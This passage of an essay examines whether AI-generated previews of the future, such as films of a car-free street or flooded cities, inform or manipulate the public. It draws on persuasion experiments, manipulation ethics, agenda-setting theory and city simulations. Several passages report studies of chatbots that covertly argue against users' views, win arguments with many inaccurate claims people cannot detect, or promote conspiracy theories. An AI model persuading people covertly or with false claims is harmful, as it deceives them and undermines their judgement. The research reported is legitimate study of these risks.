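The car-free pictures obviously show a more appealing place to live than the disaster pictures do. But the studies also asked different things of people, and supporting a hypothetical bill is easier than agreeing to make personal sacrifices. The car-free pictures also showed what the policy would achieve, whereas the disaster pictures showed a problem and left people to work out how their sacrifices would help.

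Threatening pictures seem to work better when the remedy is obvious. *Pictures Matter* (2022) describes an experiment in which 630 Americans chose 7 of 21 design features for an expansion of San Diego's airport. All read that the sea there would probably rise by about 1.5 metres by 2100, and half saw pictures of the airport edited to show the water at that level. Those who saw the water were more likely to choose reducing the climate risk to the project, with an odds ratio of 1.54. If 30% of people would choose that feature after seeing ordinary pictures, this ratio implies that about 40% would after seeing the flooded ones. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* (Nobel and Hiscox, 2025) describes an earlier study in which people became more willing to sign a petition to strengthen a local school after seeing what it would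 look like after a major earthquake.

Raising an airport or strengthening a school would protect the place in the picture, but one person's petrol tax would do almost nothing for the flooded city, which may be why viewers felt pressured. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the satellite stories changed attitudes even though some participants complained that the stories didn't include how policy could prevent an attack. The attractiveness of a picture may also matter, but none of these experiments compared attractive and threatening pictures of the same policy. The council could make that comparison by showing some residents the closed street with people walking in it, and others the open street jammed with traffic, before asking both groups the same question.

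People can also draw different lessons from the same picture. At the airport, pictures of the flood led women to choose the climate-risk feature more often, while men and Republicans became more likely to choose community health and safety. Participants who saw the flood were also less likely to choose saving energy, perhaps because they had only seven choices and wanted to protect the airport first. The pictures might therefore have failed to build support for cutting emissions if a campaign had used them for that purpose.

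### Does it have to be your street?

ClimateGAN's original promise was that pictures of a flood on people's own street would persuade them where pictures of other floods had not. This is still largely untested. The disaster experiments used fictional scenes, and Bünzli and Eppler think that familiar places could either make the danger feel more relevant or make the attempt at persuasion more obvious. The car-free pictures showed real streets, but few participants would have lived on them. In the letters experiment, using the parent's own child had no added effect. Ashkinaze and colleagues personalised their stories successfully, but they did not test the same system without the personal details.

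The best evidence that familiar places have more effect comes from a field experiment that used words instead of pictures. Before the 2023 wildfire season, Nobel and Hiscox worked with an Australian bank to email 12,985 homeowners in areas at risk. A general message about protecting their property went to 6,524 of them, and 31 clicked on a link to learn more. The other 6,461 received a message that named their suburb, and 62 clicked. Naming the suburb doubled the number of clicks among people who did not know they were in a study. But fewer than 1% of each group clicked, and a click does not show that someone went on to protect their home.

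Personal details can also backfire. Two people who wrote about the satellite attack complained that the AI had added false details, including a phone call to an aunt who had died. A picture of the baker's street with the wrong shop next door could make her doubt the rest.

### After the survey ends

A council would want to know whether a picture's effect lasts until residents vote. Karlsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that moods created in experiments usually fade within about four to seven minutes. Researchers who question people immediately may therefore be measuring their views when their emotions are strongest. Most viewers of the dementia video held to their choices six weeks later, which shows that some vivid previews can have lasting effects, but the experiments on AI pictures included no follow-up interviews. They also tested only one viewing, so they cannot show whether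 people who see such pictures every week become more convinced or stop noticing them.

Changes in behaviour are almost as poorly tested. Apart from the 50-cent donations and the clicks, researchers measured what people said they thought or would do. Dubey told Walsh that the next step was a field experiment with real petitions or votes.

None of the picture experiments checked whether support rose because people understood the policy better, though this would not be hard to do. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) describes a study of 1,201 people concerned about climate change, some of whom discussed the effects of everyday actions with a chatbot while others searched the web. Afterwards they said what they intended to do and ranked 14 actions by how much each would cut their emissions, so the researchers could compare their beliefs with the actual figures.

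The council could test its own picture in the same way before showing it to the whole town. It could show the picture to one of two random groups of residents, then ask both groups how strongly they support the closure, how many shoppers they expect afterwards, and how much traffic they think will move to the next street. If the group that saw the picture is keener on the closure but its estimates are further from the best available forecasts, the council should correct the picture or publish the forecasts beside it, then test it again.

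## When does a vivid preview inform, and when does it manipulate?

A film of the car-free street informs the baker if it shows her something true that she had overlooked. If it wins her over by fixing her attention on one sunny evening, many people would say its makers had manipulated her, even if nothing in the film is false. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and their accounts lead to opposite verdicts on some previews. Experiments with AI persuaders suggest that openness about a preview's purpose weakens its influence but leaves much of it in place. The council would learn more by testing how the preview affects people's judgement.

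### Two films of one street

Suppose the council wants the closure and has an AI system make forty short films of the closed street. It tests them on audiences and keeps the one that raises support most, which shows café tables and children on bicycles in the evening sun. The street would look like that on some evenings. The council puts its logo on the film and says openly that it chose this one to win people over.

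It also makes a plain film, which follows deliveries, buses and shoppers through a wet Tuesday. The council chooses this one because it explains the plan well. But the council hides its role by getting a local history club to share the film, so the baker doesn't know anyone is trying to influence her.

Manipulation is commonly thought to bypass reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that, taken literally, this definition covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine them. The baker can think about either film and reject it, so neither would count. A broader definition that covers any non-rational influence includes far too much, such as dressing smartly for a job interview. Graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative either, even when they tell smokers nothing new.

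In 1996, Robert Noggle proposed that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. The sunny film may give the baker no false beliefs and still draw too much of her attention to summer evenings. Noggle applies the influencer's own view of the ideals, so a council that sincerely thought the evenings deserved that much attention would not be manipulating her. Others, such as Jason Hanna, use an objective standard, under which sincerity is no excuse. But applying that standard means deciding how much attention a pleasant evening deserves compared with the bakery's takings, which is almost exactly what the residents disagree about.

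*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, whether or not that influence is rational. In one example, a woman loves martinis but shouldn't drink. If her friends parade martinis in front of her, they tempt her without manipulating her, because she knows what they are doing and can take it into account. Other friends, who know that she worries about her weight, secretly arrange for her to come across articles about the calories in alcohol. If she then stays sober, they have manipulated her, even though she agrees that she shouldn't drink. By the same reasoning, the council manipulates the baker with the plain film but not with the sunny one.

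Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, replies that people can manipulate each other openly. One of his examples, from Moti Gorin, closely resembles a vivid preview. Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her and vividly describes the pleasures of being drunk, making no secret of wanting her to relapse. Klenk thinks this is clearly manipulation. Susser and colleagues say that he coerced her if she could not resist, and that otherwise she simply acted on bad reasons.

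Klenk describes manipulators as indifferent to whether their method reveals reasons to the person they influence. He previously called them "careless", but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that this word made readers think of lazy people, when many manipulators plan meticulously. The council worked hard on its forty films, but it never asked whether the sunny one would help residents judge the closure.

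| Account of manipulation | Sunny film | Plain film |
|---|---|---|
| Influence that bypasses reason altogether | No | No |
| An attempt to make beliefs, desires or attention worse (Noggle) | Yes, if the council itself thinks the film draws too much attention to sunny evenings | No |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | Yes |
| Indifference to whether the influence reveals reasons (Klenk) | Yes | No |

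Klenk's account fits AI previews well. A developer who trains an image generator to raise support will get whatever pictures raise it, whether or not they reveal reasons, even if nobody intends to deceive. But the account is about the makers' attitude, which the baker can't see. A sincere council might have produced the same sunny film, with the same effect on her. To protect her, we also need to know how a vivid preview affects judgement.

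### How a true picture can mislead

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. In a 1973 experiment, they read out lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the sexes reversed. Of 99 people who compared the numbers of men and women, 80 wrongly thought there were more of the sex with the more famous names.

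Their related simulation heuristic applies to events that people have to imagine, which seem more likely when a story leading to them comes easily. In a study published in 1983, Tversky and Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. They asked others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that deadly. The average estimates were 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake, even though an earthquake is only one possible cause of such a flood.

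Deliberately imagining an event can have a similar effect. John Carroll found in 1978 that people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 US presidential election thought a Carter victory was more likely than did people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. In 1982, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter reported that imagining events also made people think those events were more likely to happen to them. In one of their experiments, some homeowners heard about the benefits of cable television, while others imagined themselves enjoying those benefits. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second.

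The effect depends on how easy the event is to imagine. Steven Sherman and colleagues found in 1985 that people thought they were more likely to catch a disease after imagining concrete symptoms such as headaches, but less likely after struggling to imagine vague ones. In ordinary life, ease of imagining is a rough guide to probability, because common events are usually more familiar to us. An image generator makes that guide much less useful, since it can produce a detailed picture of an unlikely future street as easily as a likely one.

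Suppose closing the street carries a 5% chance of costing the shops £100,000, while a smaller traffic scheme would cost them £8,000 for certain. The average loss from closure is 0.05 × £100,000 = £5,000, so closure is better by £3,000. Then the baker sees a realistic picture of boarded-up shops, and the 5% chance starts to feel like 10%. Closure now seems to cost £10,000 on average, so she chooses the smaller scheme. The picture may accurately show how the street would look after such a loss, but it misleads her by making the loss feel likelier than 8%, the chance at which the two options would cost the same on average.

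Choosing the smaller scheme can still be reasonable. People pay for insurance because they would rather accept a small, certain loss than risk ruin, and the baker might have the same motive. Asking her how likely she thinks the £100,000 loss is would help show whether the picture has distorted her belief. If she says 10%, it has, but if she still says 5%, she may be choosing to insure herself.

A picture can also affect a choice without changing the probability someone states. In a 2001 study by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people said how much they would pay to avoid various risks. The typical person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful electric shock, the figures were $7 and $10. Participants knew the probabilities but largely ignored them when deciding how much to pay to avoid the shock.

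### What dry figures leave out

Figures can distort a choice too. Suppose the chance of losing £100,000 is 10%, but the council prints it in a table on page 40 of a report, and it feels like 5% to the baker. She will favour closure, although it would cost the shops £2,000 more on average than the smaller scheme. A picture that made the loss feel twice as likely would lead her to the better option. The same picture can therefore mislead people about one risk and correct their neglect of another.

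There is good evidence of such neglect. In 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people $5 and the chance to donate some of it. Those who read statistics about hunger affecting millions of Africans gave $1.14 on average, while those who read about one hungry girl gave $2.38. People who read both gave only $1.43. The experiment doesn't show how much people ought to give, but it is hard to justify giving less for millions of people than for one of them.

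Publishing only a table would not make the council neutral because, as Velleman's objection implies, the choice of format can change what people want. A surgeon faces the same problem when deciding whether to say that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die. Some defenders of nudges, which are subtle changes in how choices are presented, conclude that deliberately choosing a frame isn't manipulative, because some frame is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that a man on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into people, but still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door.

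Graphic warnings on cigarette packets are probably the best-studied attempt to correct neglect with pictures. Their clearest effect is on feelings. A 2016 review by Seth Noar and colleagues pooled 37 experiments with more than 33,000 people. Compared with text, pictures held attention better, provoked stronger emotions and increased smokers' intentions to quit.

The evidence on behaviour is more mixed. In a 2016 trial by Noel Brewer and colleagues, 2,149 American smokers had either pictorial or text warnings on their packets for four weeks. Of those with pictures, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% of those with text. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for at least a week. But in a three-month trial with 357 smokers, published by David Strong and colleagues in 2021, graphic packets made people think more about quitting but did not reduce how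 much they smoked.

Pictures seem to have had their smallest effect on what smokers knew. Brewer's team found that their warnings worked mainly by attracting attention, causing unpleasant feelings and prompting conversations, and saw little sign that smokers had changed their beliefs about the risks. Canadian smokers became much more likely than smokers elsewhere to know that smoking causes impotence, but Canadian packets stated this in words as well as illustrating it.

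Graphic warnings therefore work largely by making a known danger feel more important, which is what worries critics of vivid previews. But the warnings are easier to defend than the sunny film. Smoking kills up to half of the people who never quit, so strong feelings about it are appropriate. Most smokers also say they want to stop, so those feelings push them towards something they already want. The council can't defend its film this way while nobody knows how closure would affect the shops.

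American courts have had to draw a similar line. In 2012, a federal appeals court struck down a set of graphic cigarette warnings, partly because it saw the images as meant to provoke emotion rather than inform. The Food and Drug Administration then developed new warnings and tested, among other things, whether people reported learning from them. In 2024, another appeals court held that these warnings were factual.

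### AI persuasion in the open

If people could discount any influence they knew about, the council would only need to be open about its purpose. Recent experiments with AI persuaders test whether people can do this, although they used text rather than pictures.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21.

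This shows that influence can be large without being hidden. It doesn't show that a hidden argument is weaker than the same argument made openly, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, and some participants may have encountered very little persuasion. Velez and colleagues think earlier experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. That reassurance applies less to previews, since residents who come to a council's film screening have already agreed to watch one.

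Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave 1,500 British adults the same persuasive chatbot and varied only what participants learned about it, to isolate the effect of disclosure. The researchers chose policy issues on which people had proved easy to persuade.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
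|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's persuasive purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, probably because nearly everyone had already realised they were talking to a chatbot. Learning the chatbot's purpose and instructions made people argue back more and halved its effect, which supports Susser and colleagues' view that awareness helps people resist. But the other half remained, even though these people had just read that the chatbot had instructions to persuade them and to hide that aim.

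Some of the remaining shift was probably ordinary persuasion, as defenders of the hidden-influence account could say, because the chatbot may have given people good reasons. However, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that bad reasons may work about as well. Their AI systems changed people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, apparently because the systems made many more factual claims. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. People could hardly tell when they were getting false information. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and the feeling that the persuader had made things up was 0.05.

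A false claim could be counted as a hidden influence, because the listener doesn't know it is false. The account would then cover many of these conversations, but not the sunny film, since the film contains no false claims and the council has disclosed its purpose. The account could cover the film if "hidden" included any effect on viewers' minds that they fail to notice, but then almost every moving picture would be manipulative, including honest ones. Concealment is a good reason to object to how the council shared the plain film, but its absence does not show that the sunny film is harmless.

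### Tests for an informative preview

The most obvious test is whether the preview makes rival options equally vivid. If the council shows the closed street on a June evening, it should show the smaller scheme on the same evening, with the same care. This would prevent the simplest kind of bias, but it isn't enough. Suppose films of both options double how bad each loss feels. The average losses of £5,000 and £8,000 will feel like £10,000 and £16,000, and the baker will still prefer closure. But if the films double how likely each loss feels, closure will feel like a £10,000 loss, while the smaller scheme will still feel like £8,000 because its loss is already certain. The baker will then prefer the smaller scheme. Equally vivid films can therefore still bias a choice by exaggerating unlikely outcomes.

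The preview should therefore also state probabilities, preferably as part of the picture. For a 5% risk, the council could show twenty versions of the closed street, one of them with boarded-up shops. The future-self avatars came without probabilities, so participants who met one for each option never learned how likely they were to end up with either contented life.

As with its still picture, the council should also check viewers' beliefs against the best forecast. Suppose the baker puts the chance of the £100,000 loss at 12% before watching a film and 20% afterwards, when the best forecast is 5%. Her error has grown from 7 points to 15, so the film fails this check, even if she feels that she learned a lot. Asking her whether the film was informative would not reveal the problem. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues,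 2026) reports experiments in which people whose AI system argued for a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative than did people whose system argued against one. Instructing the AI to provide only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

Accurate beliefs are not enough either. The electric shock study suggests that a film could change the baker's choice without changing her estimates. If that happens, the council could wait and ask her again, though a week may be too short. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of a chatbot's effect remained after one month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

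The delay test, which checks whether a choice lasts, is better at showing whether the council should rely on that choice than whether the film manipulated anyone. People may abandon a choice because they forgot their good reasons for it, and they can hold a false belief for years. If support for the closure would vanish within months, the council shouldn't treat a vote taken on the night of the screening as the residents' settled view.

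Finally, the council should check whether residents still make the same choice after watching an opponent's preview. The retail park or the shopkeepers' association could make its own film with the same tools. Half the residents could watch the council's film first, and the other half the opponent's. If residents tend to side with whichever film they saw last, neither has given them a settled view. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could undo the effect of an AI that had promoted a conspiracy theory, so an opponent can repair some of the damage done by a misleading preview.

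The two sides' films should be the same length. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted their AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters they had coached. Both sides should also work from the same forecast. If the opponent's film makes a 5% risk feel like 10% and the council's makes it feel like 1%, the baker may believe whichever film is better made. If both films have to include the same twenty streets, each side can still argue about what the one boarded-up street would mean for the town, but neither can make it look like the typical outcome.

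## Who decides which futures people are shown?

Someone has to choose which futures to preview, and that person, the agenda setter, can sway the decision without showing anything false. For example, a council and its opponents could both show residents the same twenty simulations of a street closure and still leave out a plan that most residents would have preferred. Some safeguards make this power harder to abuse, but none removes it.

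Suppose the town's plan involves ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether to close the street, let vans in until ten, run more buses or build a car park behind the station. These choices make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations possible, so residents who see three possible futures have seen about 0.3% of them. Watching a two-minute film of every combination would take about 34 hours.

That percentage overstates the problem, because many of the futures would be nearly identical. If each feature had the same effect regardless of the others, eleven films would be enough: one of the street as it is and one of each of the ten changes on its own. But a closure that would hurt trade by itself might help it if drivers could park behind the station. A council that wanted to defeat the closure could show people a fully accurate film of it without the car park.

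The agenda setter also has to make other choices, and each can favour one side.

| Choice | A preview that favours closure | A preview that favours the open street |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Closure with a new car park | Closure without one |
| Time horizon | Three years | Three months |
| Outcomes measured | Noise, accidents and visitors | Takings, rents and journey times |
| People represented | Parents and tenants above the shops | Shopkeepers and drivers from the villages |
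| Where the story stops | A new café opens | The landlord raises the baker's rent |

Suppose closure would cut takings by 12% for six months and then raise them 4% above their original level. Average takings would be down by 4% over the first year but up by about 1.3% over three years. A simulation would show a net gain only if it covered more than two years. The average also wouldn't show whether some shops ran out of money before takings recovered.

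Software can also influence which futures people consider. The system that generated a third option for people meeting their simulated future selves did this, and a digital twin of a city can preview changes only to things its designers included. A forecaster who picks one of several self-consistent forecasts has similar power.

### Options that nobody sees

Bachrach and Baratz argued in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) that researchers who study power only through decisions miss one "face" of it. Powerful people can also limit debate to "safe" issues, which the paper calls nondecision-making. If the council previews a full closure, a part-time closure and a one-way street, residents may argue about all three and never discuss a charge for parking at the retail park.

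Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that this idea confuses covert control with a more general bias in how politics works. The council may have suppressed the parking charge, or it may never have thought of it. With AI previews, investigators could sometimes tell which happened, because software can record every future that someone generated but did not show, though not the futures that nobody asked for.

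How often an issue is shown matters, as well as what is left out. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues concerned them most, and found that their priorities matched those of the news media. They argued that readers judge an issue's importance partly by the amount and position of its coverage. Most later comparisons have found correlations of at least 0.5, although part of the correlation may arise because editors follow their readers' interests. A council that makes nine films about noise and one about takings might lead residents to see noise as the main issue.

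### How the order of votes can decide the result

Suppose three residents are choosing between full closure (A), closure with vans allowed until ten (B) and the open street (C).

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | A | B | C |
| Baker | B | C | A |
| Driver from the villages | C | A | B |

The baker's ranking follows from her original scores of 6.3, 5.8 and 5.2. The driver wants the street open, but would rather it were always closed than have to remember the hours.

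Although each resident ranks the plans consistently, the majority's preferences form a cycle. Two of the three residents prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the chair holds a vote between two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes determines which plan wins.

| Order of votes | Winner if residents vote for the plan they prefer each time | Winner if residents look ahead |
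|---|---|---|
| B against C, then the winner against A | A | C |
| A against C, then the winner against B | B | A |
| A against B, then the winner against C | C | B |

In the last row, a parent who looks ahead sees that A would beat B but then lose to C, so she votes for B, which can beat C. This defeats the chair's simplest trick, but a chair who expects parents to look ahead can still get any of the three plans by choosing a different order.

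McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that an agenda setter can generally reach any outcome through a suitable series of majority votes when voters don't look ahead and policies differ in several ways at once, such as opening hours, parking and cost. McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) added that the outcome could even be worse for everybody.

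Real votes are seldom so easy to control. A majority is usually much easier to steer towards the centre of opinion than away from it, and voters who look ahead can limit an agenda setter who has to fix the order of votes in advance. But Ali, Bernheim and colleagues found in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (2023) that an agenda setter who can choose each proposal after seeing the previous result still often gets their favourite outcome.

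Suppose the street is open, the council prefers A to B and B to C, and there will be two votes. The council first proposes B. Residents who look ahead know that if they reject B, the council will propose it again and it will pass. If they accept B, the council will propose A next, and A will beat B. The first vote therefore decides whether the final result is B or A. The parent and the driver prefer A, so they vote for B in the first round and A in the second. The council gets full closure, although two of the three residents would rather have kept the street open.

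An AI system that can make a new preview overnight would help the council adapt its proposals in this way. The council also benefits from a deadline. Ali and colleagues cite research showing that agenda setters have much less power when voters can keep reopening a question, so residents have reason to be suspicious of a deadline with no obvious purpose.

After their flying club had to choose a fleet of aircraft, Plott and Levine studied how agendas influence group decisions (*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, 1978). Earlier discussions had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and the club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had preferences of their own and a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that a group's decision can sometimes be controlled through the agenda alone, but they did not know how widely this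 applies.

### Pictures that follow opinion

Search engines already choose which pictures of the future many people see. Berkebile-Weinberg, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Internet Image Search Outputs Propagate Climate Change Sentiment and Impact Policy Support*, studied Google's image results on climate change in 49 countries. According to Columbia Business School, they made each search appear to come from the country being studied and used a private browser so that personal history wouldn't affect the results. They asked 383 people to rate the emotional effect of the images. The images were rated as more emotional in countries where people were already more concerned about climate change, but not in countries where its effects were worse.

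According to Stanford University, searches in Argentina tend to produce images of burning homes, while searches in Estonia are more likely to produce icebergs, polar bears or charts. In a follow-up experiment, nearly 900 people saw images from countries with high or low concern about climate change. Those who saw the high-concern images felt more threatened, supported climate policies more and were more inclined to do things like buy an electric car. The experiment compared the two sets of images with each other, so the high-concern images may have raised concern or the low-concern images may have lowered it.

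Together, the results suggest that public concern affects the pictures, which then reinforce the concern. But the researchers did not follow any country over time to see whether this happens. They also could not tell whether Google's algorithm responds to local users or websites in worried countries publish more dramatic pictures.

A system that picked previews to suit each resident could create the same loop within one town. It might show empty shops to people who already worry about trade and café tables to people who already want quiet. Selection can also affect who appears in the images. Pearce and De Gaetano (2021), in *Google Images, Climate Change, and the Disappearance of Humans*, tracked twelve years of top image results and found that people had disappeared from them.

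### Simulated voters in campaigns

Political parties often use focus groups, small guided discussions, to choose messages for voters. With simulated voters, a party could test hundreds of pictures of the future in an afternoon and show the public only those that did best.

In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) propose rules for when parties should use simulated voters. They think a party always needs real people to study how political views form through conversation. Simulated voters can help a party compare messages, but it needs better evidence as the stakes rise. Personas invented by a language model may be good enough for internal brainstorming. Before paying for advertisements, the party should check the simulation against real people and base its final decision on live focus groups or experiments.

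Simulated people tend to be too alike. Novelli told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that outliers are important in politics because they influence others and can shift opinion. If a party's simulation leaves out people who work nights, a plan for late buses may test badly, and the party may never show it to the real night workers who would have campaigned for it.

Parties may also go "results shopping", commissioning simulations until one gives the answer they want. If a simulation has a 20% chance of favouring a weak plan by luck, ten independent runs have an 89% chance of producing at least one favourable result. Novelli and colleagues note that people in Britain's Labour Party have leaked or selectively used findings from ordinary focus groups to win internal arguments. So it matters who commissions a simulation and who sees the raw results. Novelli and colleagues also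 worry that parties that rely on simulations will gradually lose their skill at interpreting real conversations, but accept that a party that could never afford focus groups might benefit.

The polling company Ipsos tried AI personas during the 2024 British general election. Ipsos' *Marginal Moments* reports that after reading statements from local candidates, four out of five personas preferred a candidate from a party they had not preferred before. News summaries of the debates had little effect. Ipsos warned that the personas could not fully reproduce human decisions. A campaign that ignored this warning might spend heavily on local statements that few real voters read.

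Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaign technology, told Karpas she fears that politicians will use AI to learn what the public thinks and then present that artificial picture back to the public. Voters would then be choosing between futures selected to please simulated people.

### From politicians to modelling teams

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, worry that simulations will move authority from accountable politicians to the teams that build them and the people who commission them. A councillor who puts trade ahead of quiet has to defend that choice at the next election, but a modeller who measures takings and not noise may have the same effect on the decision without anyone noticing that the choice was political.

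They propose three preconditions for using simulations of society in policy:

1. **Do not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results.** Modellers should check them against what members of those groups report, not just historical data, which may reflect past discrimination. If they can't, they should leave the group out of the simulation and say so prominently.
2. **Do not simulate people without their participation.** The people affected should help to choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and should be able to challenge how officials interpret the results.
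3. **Do not simulate without accountability.** The official record should show who made each important choice. Whoever commissions the simulation should not control the checks on its accuracy, and people harmed by its use need a way to contest it.

The first precondition could backfire if officials ignored the warning. If the council left night workers out of the simulation because it could not check their simulated behaviour, the closure might look harmless partly because the people it would harm were left out. The council would have to ask night workers directly how the closure would affect them.

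Giving some authority to modellers can be acceptable, since few councillors can calculate how traffic will spread through a town. The danger is greatest when technical staff settle questions of value, such as whose losses to count. The third precondition would help most here because it would let residents find out who made that choice.

### Four remedies

Residents chosen by lot could ask for futures that the council had overlooked, such as one with a parking charge at the retail park. But someone still has to turn their requests into a simulation, and asking about deliveries to the villages will achieve little if the program cannot represent them. Residents may also ask only about things they already know, so they should be able to request more scenarios after seeing the first results.

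Opponents could build rival simulations. The shopkeepers could test a longer time horizon or a different car park, just as they could answer the council's film with their own. But the retail park can afford a much better simulation than the tenants can. The council could pay for the tenants' version and give every group the same data, though all the groups might still overlook the same people.

The council could choose futures at random or by computer search. Random choice would stop it from picking its favourites. But if the bakery closes in a tenth of the possible futures, three futures chosen at random would include no closure about 73% of the time. Choosing thirty would reduce that to about 4%, but few residents would watch thirty films. Somebody would also still have to write the list of features, and many random combinations of them would be impractical.

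A computer can search far more combinations of actions than people can watch. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) tested such a search on ways to reduce harms from AI in the media. Members of the public had suggested 31 actions against political manipulation, which can be combined in more than two billion ways. The program starts with about 200 random combinations. It then repeatedly favours those that score well, mixes parts of them together and makes occasional random changes, until it stops finding better ones.

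To score a combination of actions, a language model rewrites three short stories about the near future as if those actions were in force. A model then rates how severe and widespread the harm seems. The final score rewards public support for the actions and reductions in harm, and subtracts the actions' estimated cost.

Someone still sets the agenda in the search by choosing how much each part of the score counts. Across the three harms studied, the program usually recommended one or two actions when the parts had equal weight, but an average of 11 when only harm counted. Barnett and colleagues see it as an advantage that users must choose these weights openly, and they present the results as a starting point for debate. The scores also measure how harmful the stories seem, which may differ from the policies' real effects.

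The research team estimated the costs itself, and any of its four members could rule out an action as unworkable. For political manipulation, these vetoes left 22 of the 31 actions and removed 99.8% of the possible combinations. The team rejected making social media companies label AI-generated posts, for example, because it considered this technically infeasible. Barnett and colleagues suggest that governments could let experts remove unworkable options, run the search, estimate the costs and then hold a public vote. The public would need to see the rejected options too, or the experts could decide much of the result before anyone voted.

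**Developers could publish every design choice.** Luo and colleagues want developers to report who built a simulation, whom they consulted, how they tested it and how people have used it. Few residents would read such a report, but journalists and opponents could. Publishing the list of scenarios and the number of runs before seeing any results would also make it much easier to detect whether someone had picked only the results they liked. However, companies may refuse to reveal how their products work, and full disclosure can be dangerous. Luo and colleagues note that a good simulation of immigrants' behaviour could help a government improve services for them or deport them more effectively. An independent inspector could examine details that are too sensitive to publish.

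The council could combine these remedies. If residents had time for four films, it could make one, pay its opponents to make another, let residents chosen by lot request the third, and draw the fourth at random from the remaining workable plans. Before any films are made, it should publish the list of features and let residents add to it. Adding the retail park's parking charge would double the number of possible futures to 2,048, but residents would at least know that the charge was an option.

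## What happens when governments and cities use simulations with the public?

Several European cities have invited residents to explore planned changes in a digital model of the city, or city twin. Residents have mostly supplied data, looked at plans and commented on them. This can help people remember a plan, but there is hardly any evidence that it leads to better decisions. Simulations with language-model agents have involved the public even less. In the most detailed account of officials using one, the officials were planning an evacuation and already agreed on the goal.

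### What a city twin contains

Herrenberg is a German town of 30,000 people with heavy traffic around its medieval centre, so its digital twin is a good guide to what the car-free town might build. *Urban Digital Twins for Smart Cities and Citizens* (Dembski, Wössner and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype whose parts fall into four groups.

| Part | In Herrenberg | What it could show about closing a street |
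|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional model | Official data on land and buildings, with laser scans of the old centre | How a new bus shelter would look |
| Live data | Readings of fine dust, temperature and humidity from sensors at residents' homes | Whether the air gets cleaner afterwards |
| Models of physical flows | Simulated traffic, and the wind that spreads its pollution | Which streets would get the extra cars and fumes |
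| Interface | A projection wall with 3D glasses, and a room with images on five sides | What the street would be like to walk along |

One model estimates how much traffic a street is likely to attract based on how it connects to other streets. The researchers combined those estimates with the sensor readings and the simulated wind to estimate pollution even in streets without sensors. The same approach could simulate flooding.

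Most city twins represent buildings and flows much better than people. Azadi, Kasraian and colleagues (2025), in *What Have Urban Digital Twins Contributed to Urban Planning and Decision Making?*, reviewed 88 articles and noted that very few prototypes include information such as residents' preferences or perceptions of a place. Herrenberg's twin can show how traffic would change if fewer people drove, but that is different from predicting how many would stop driving if the council closed a street.

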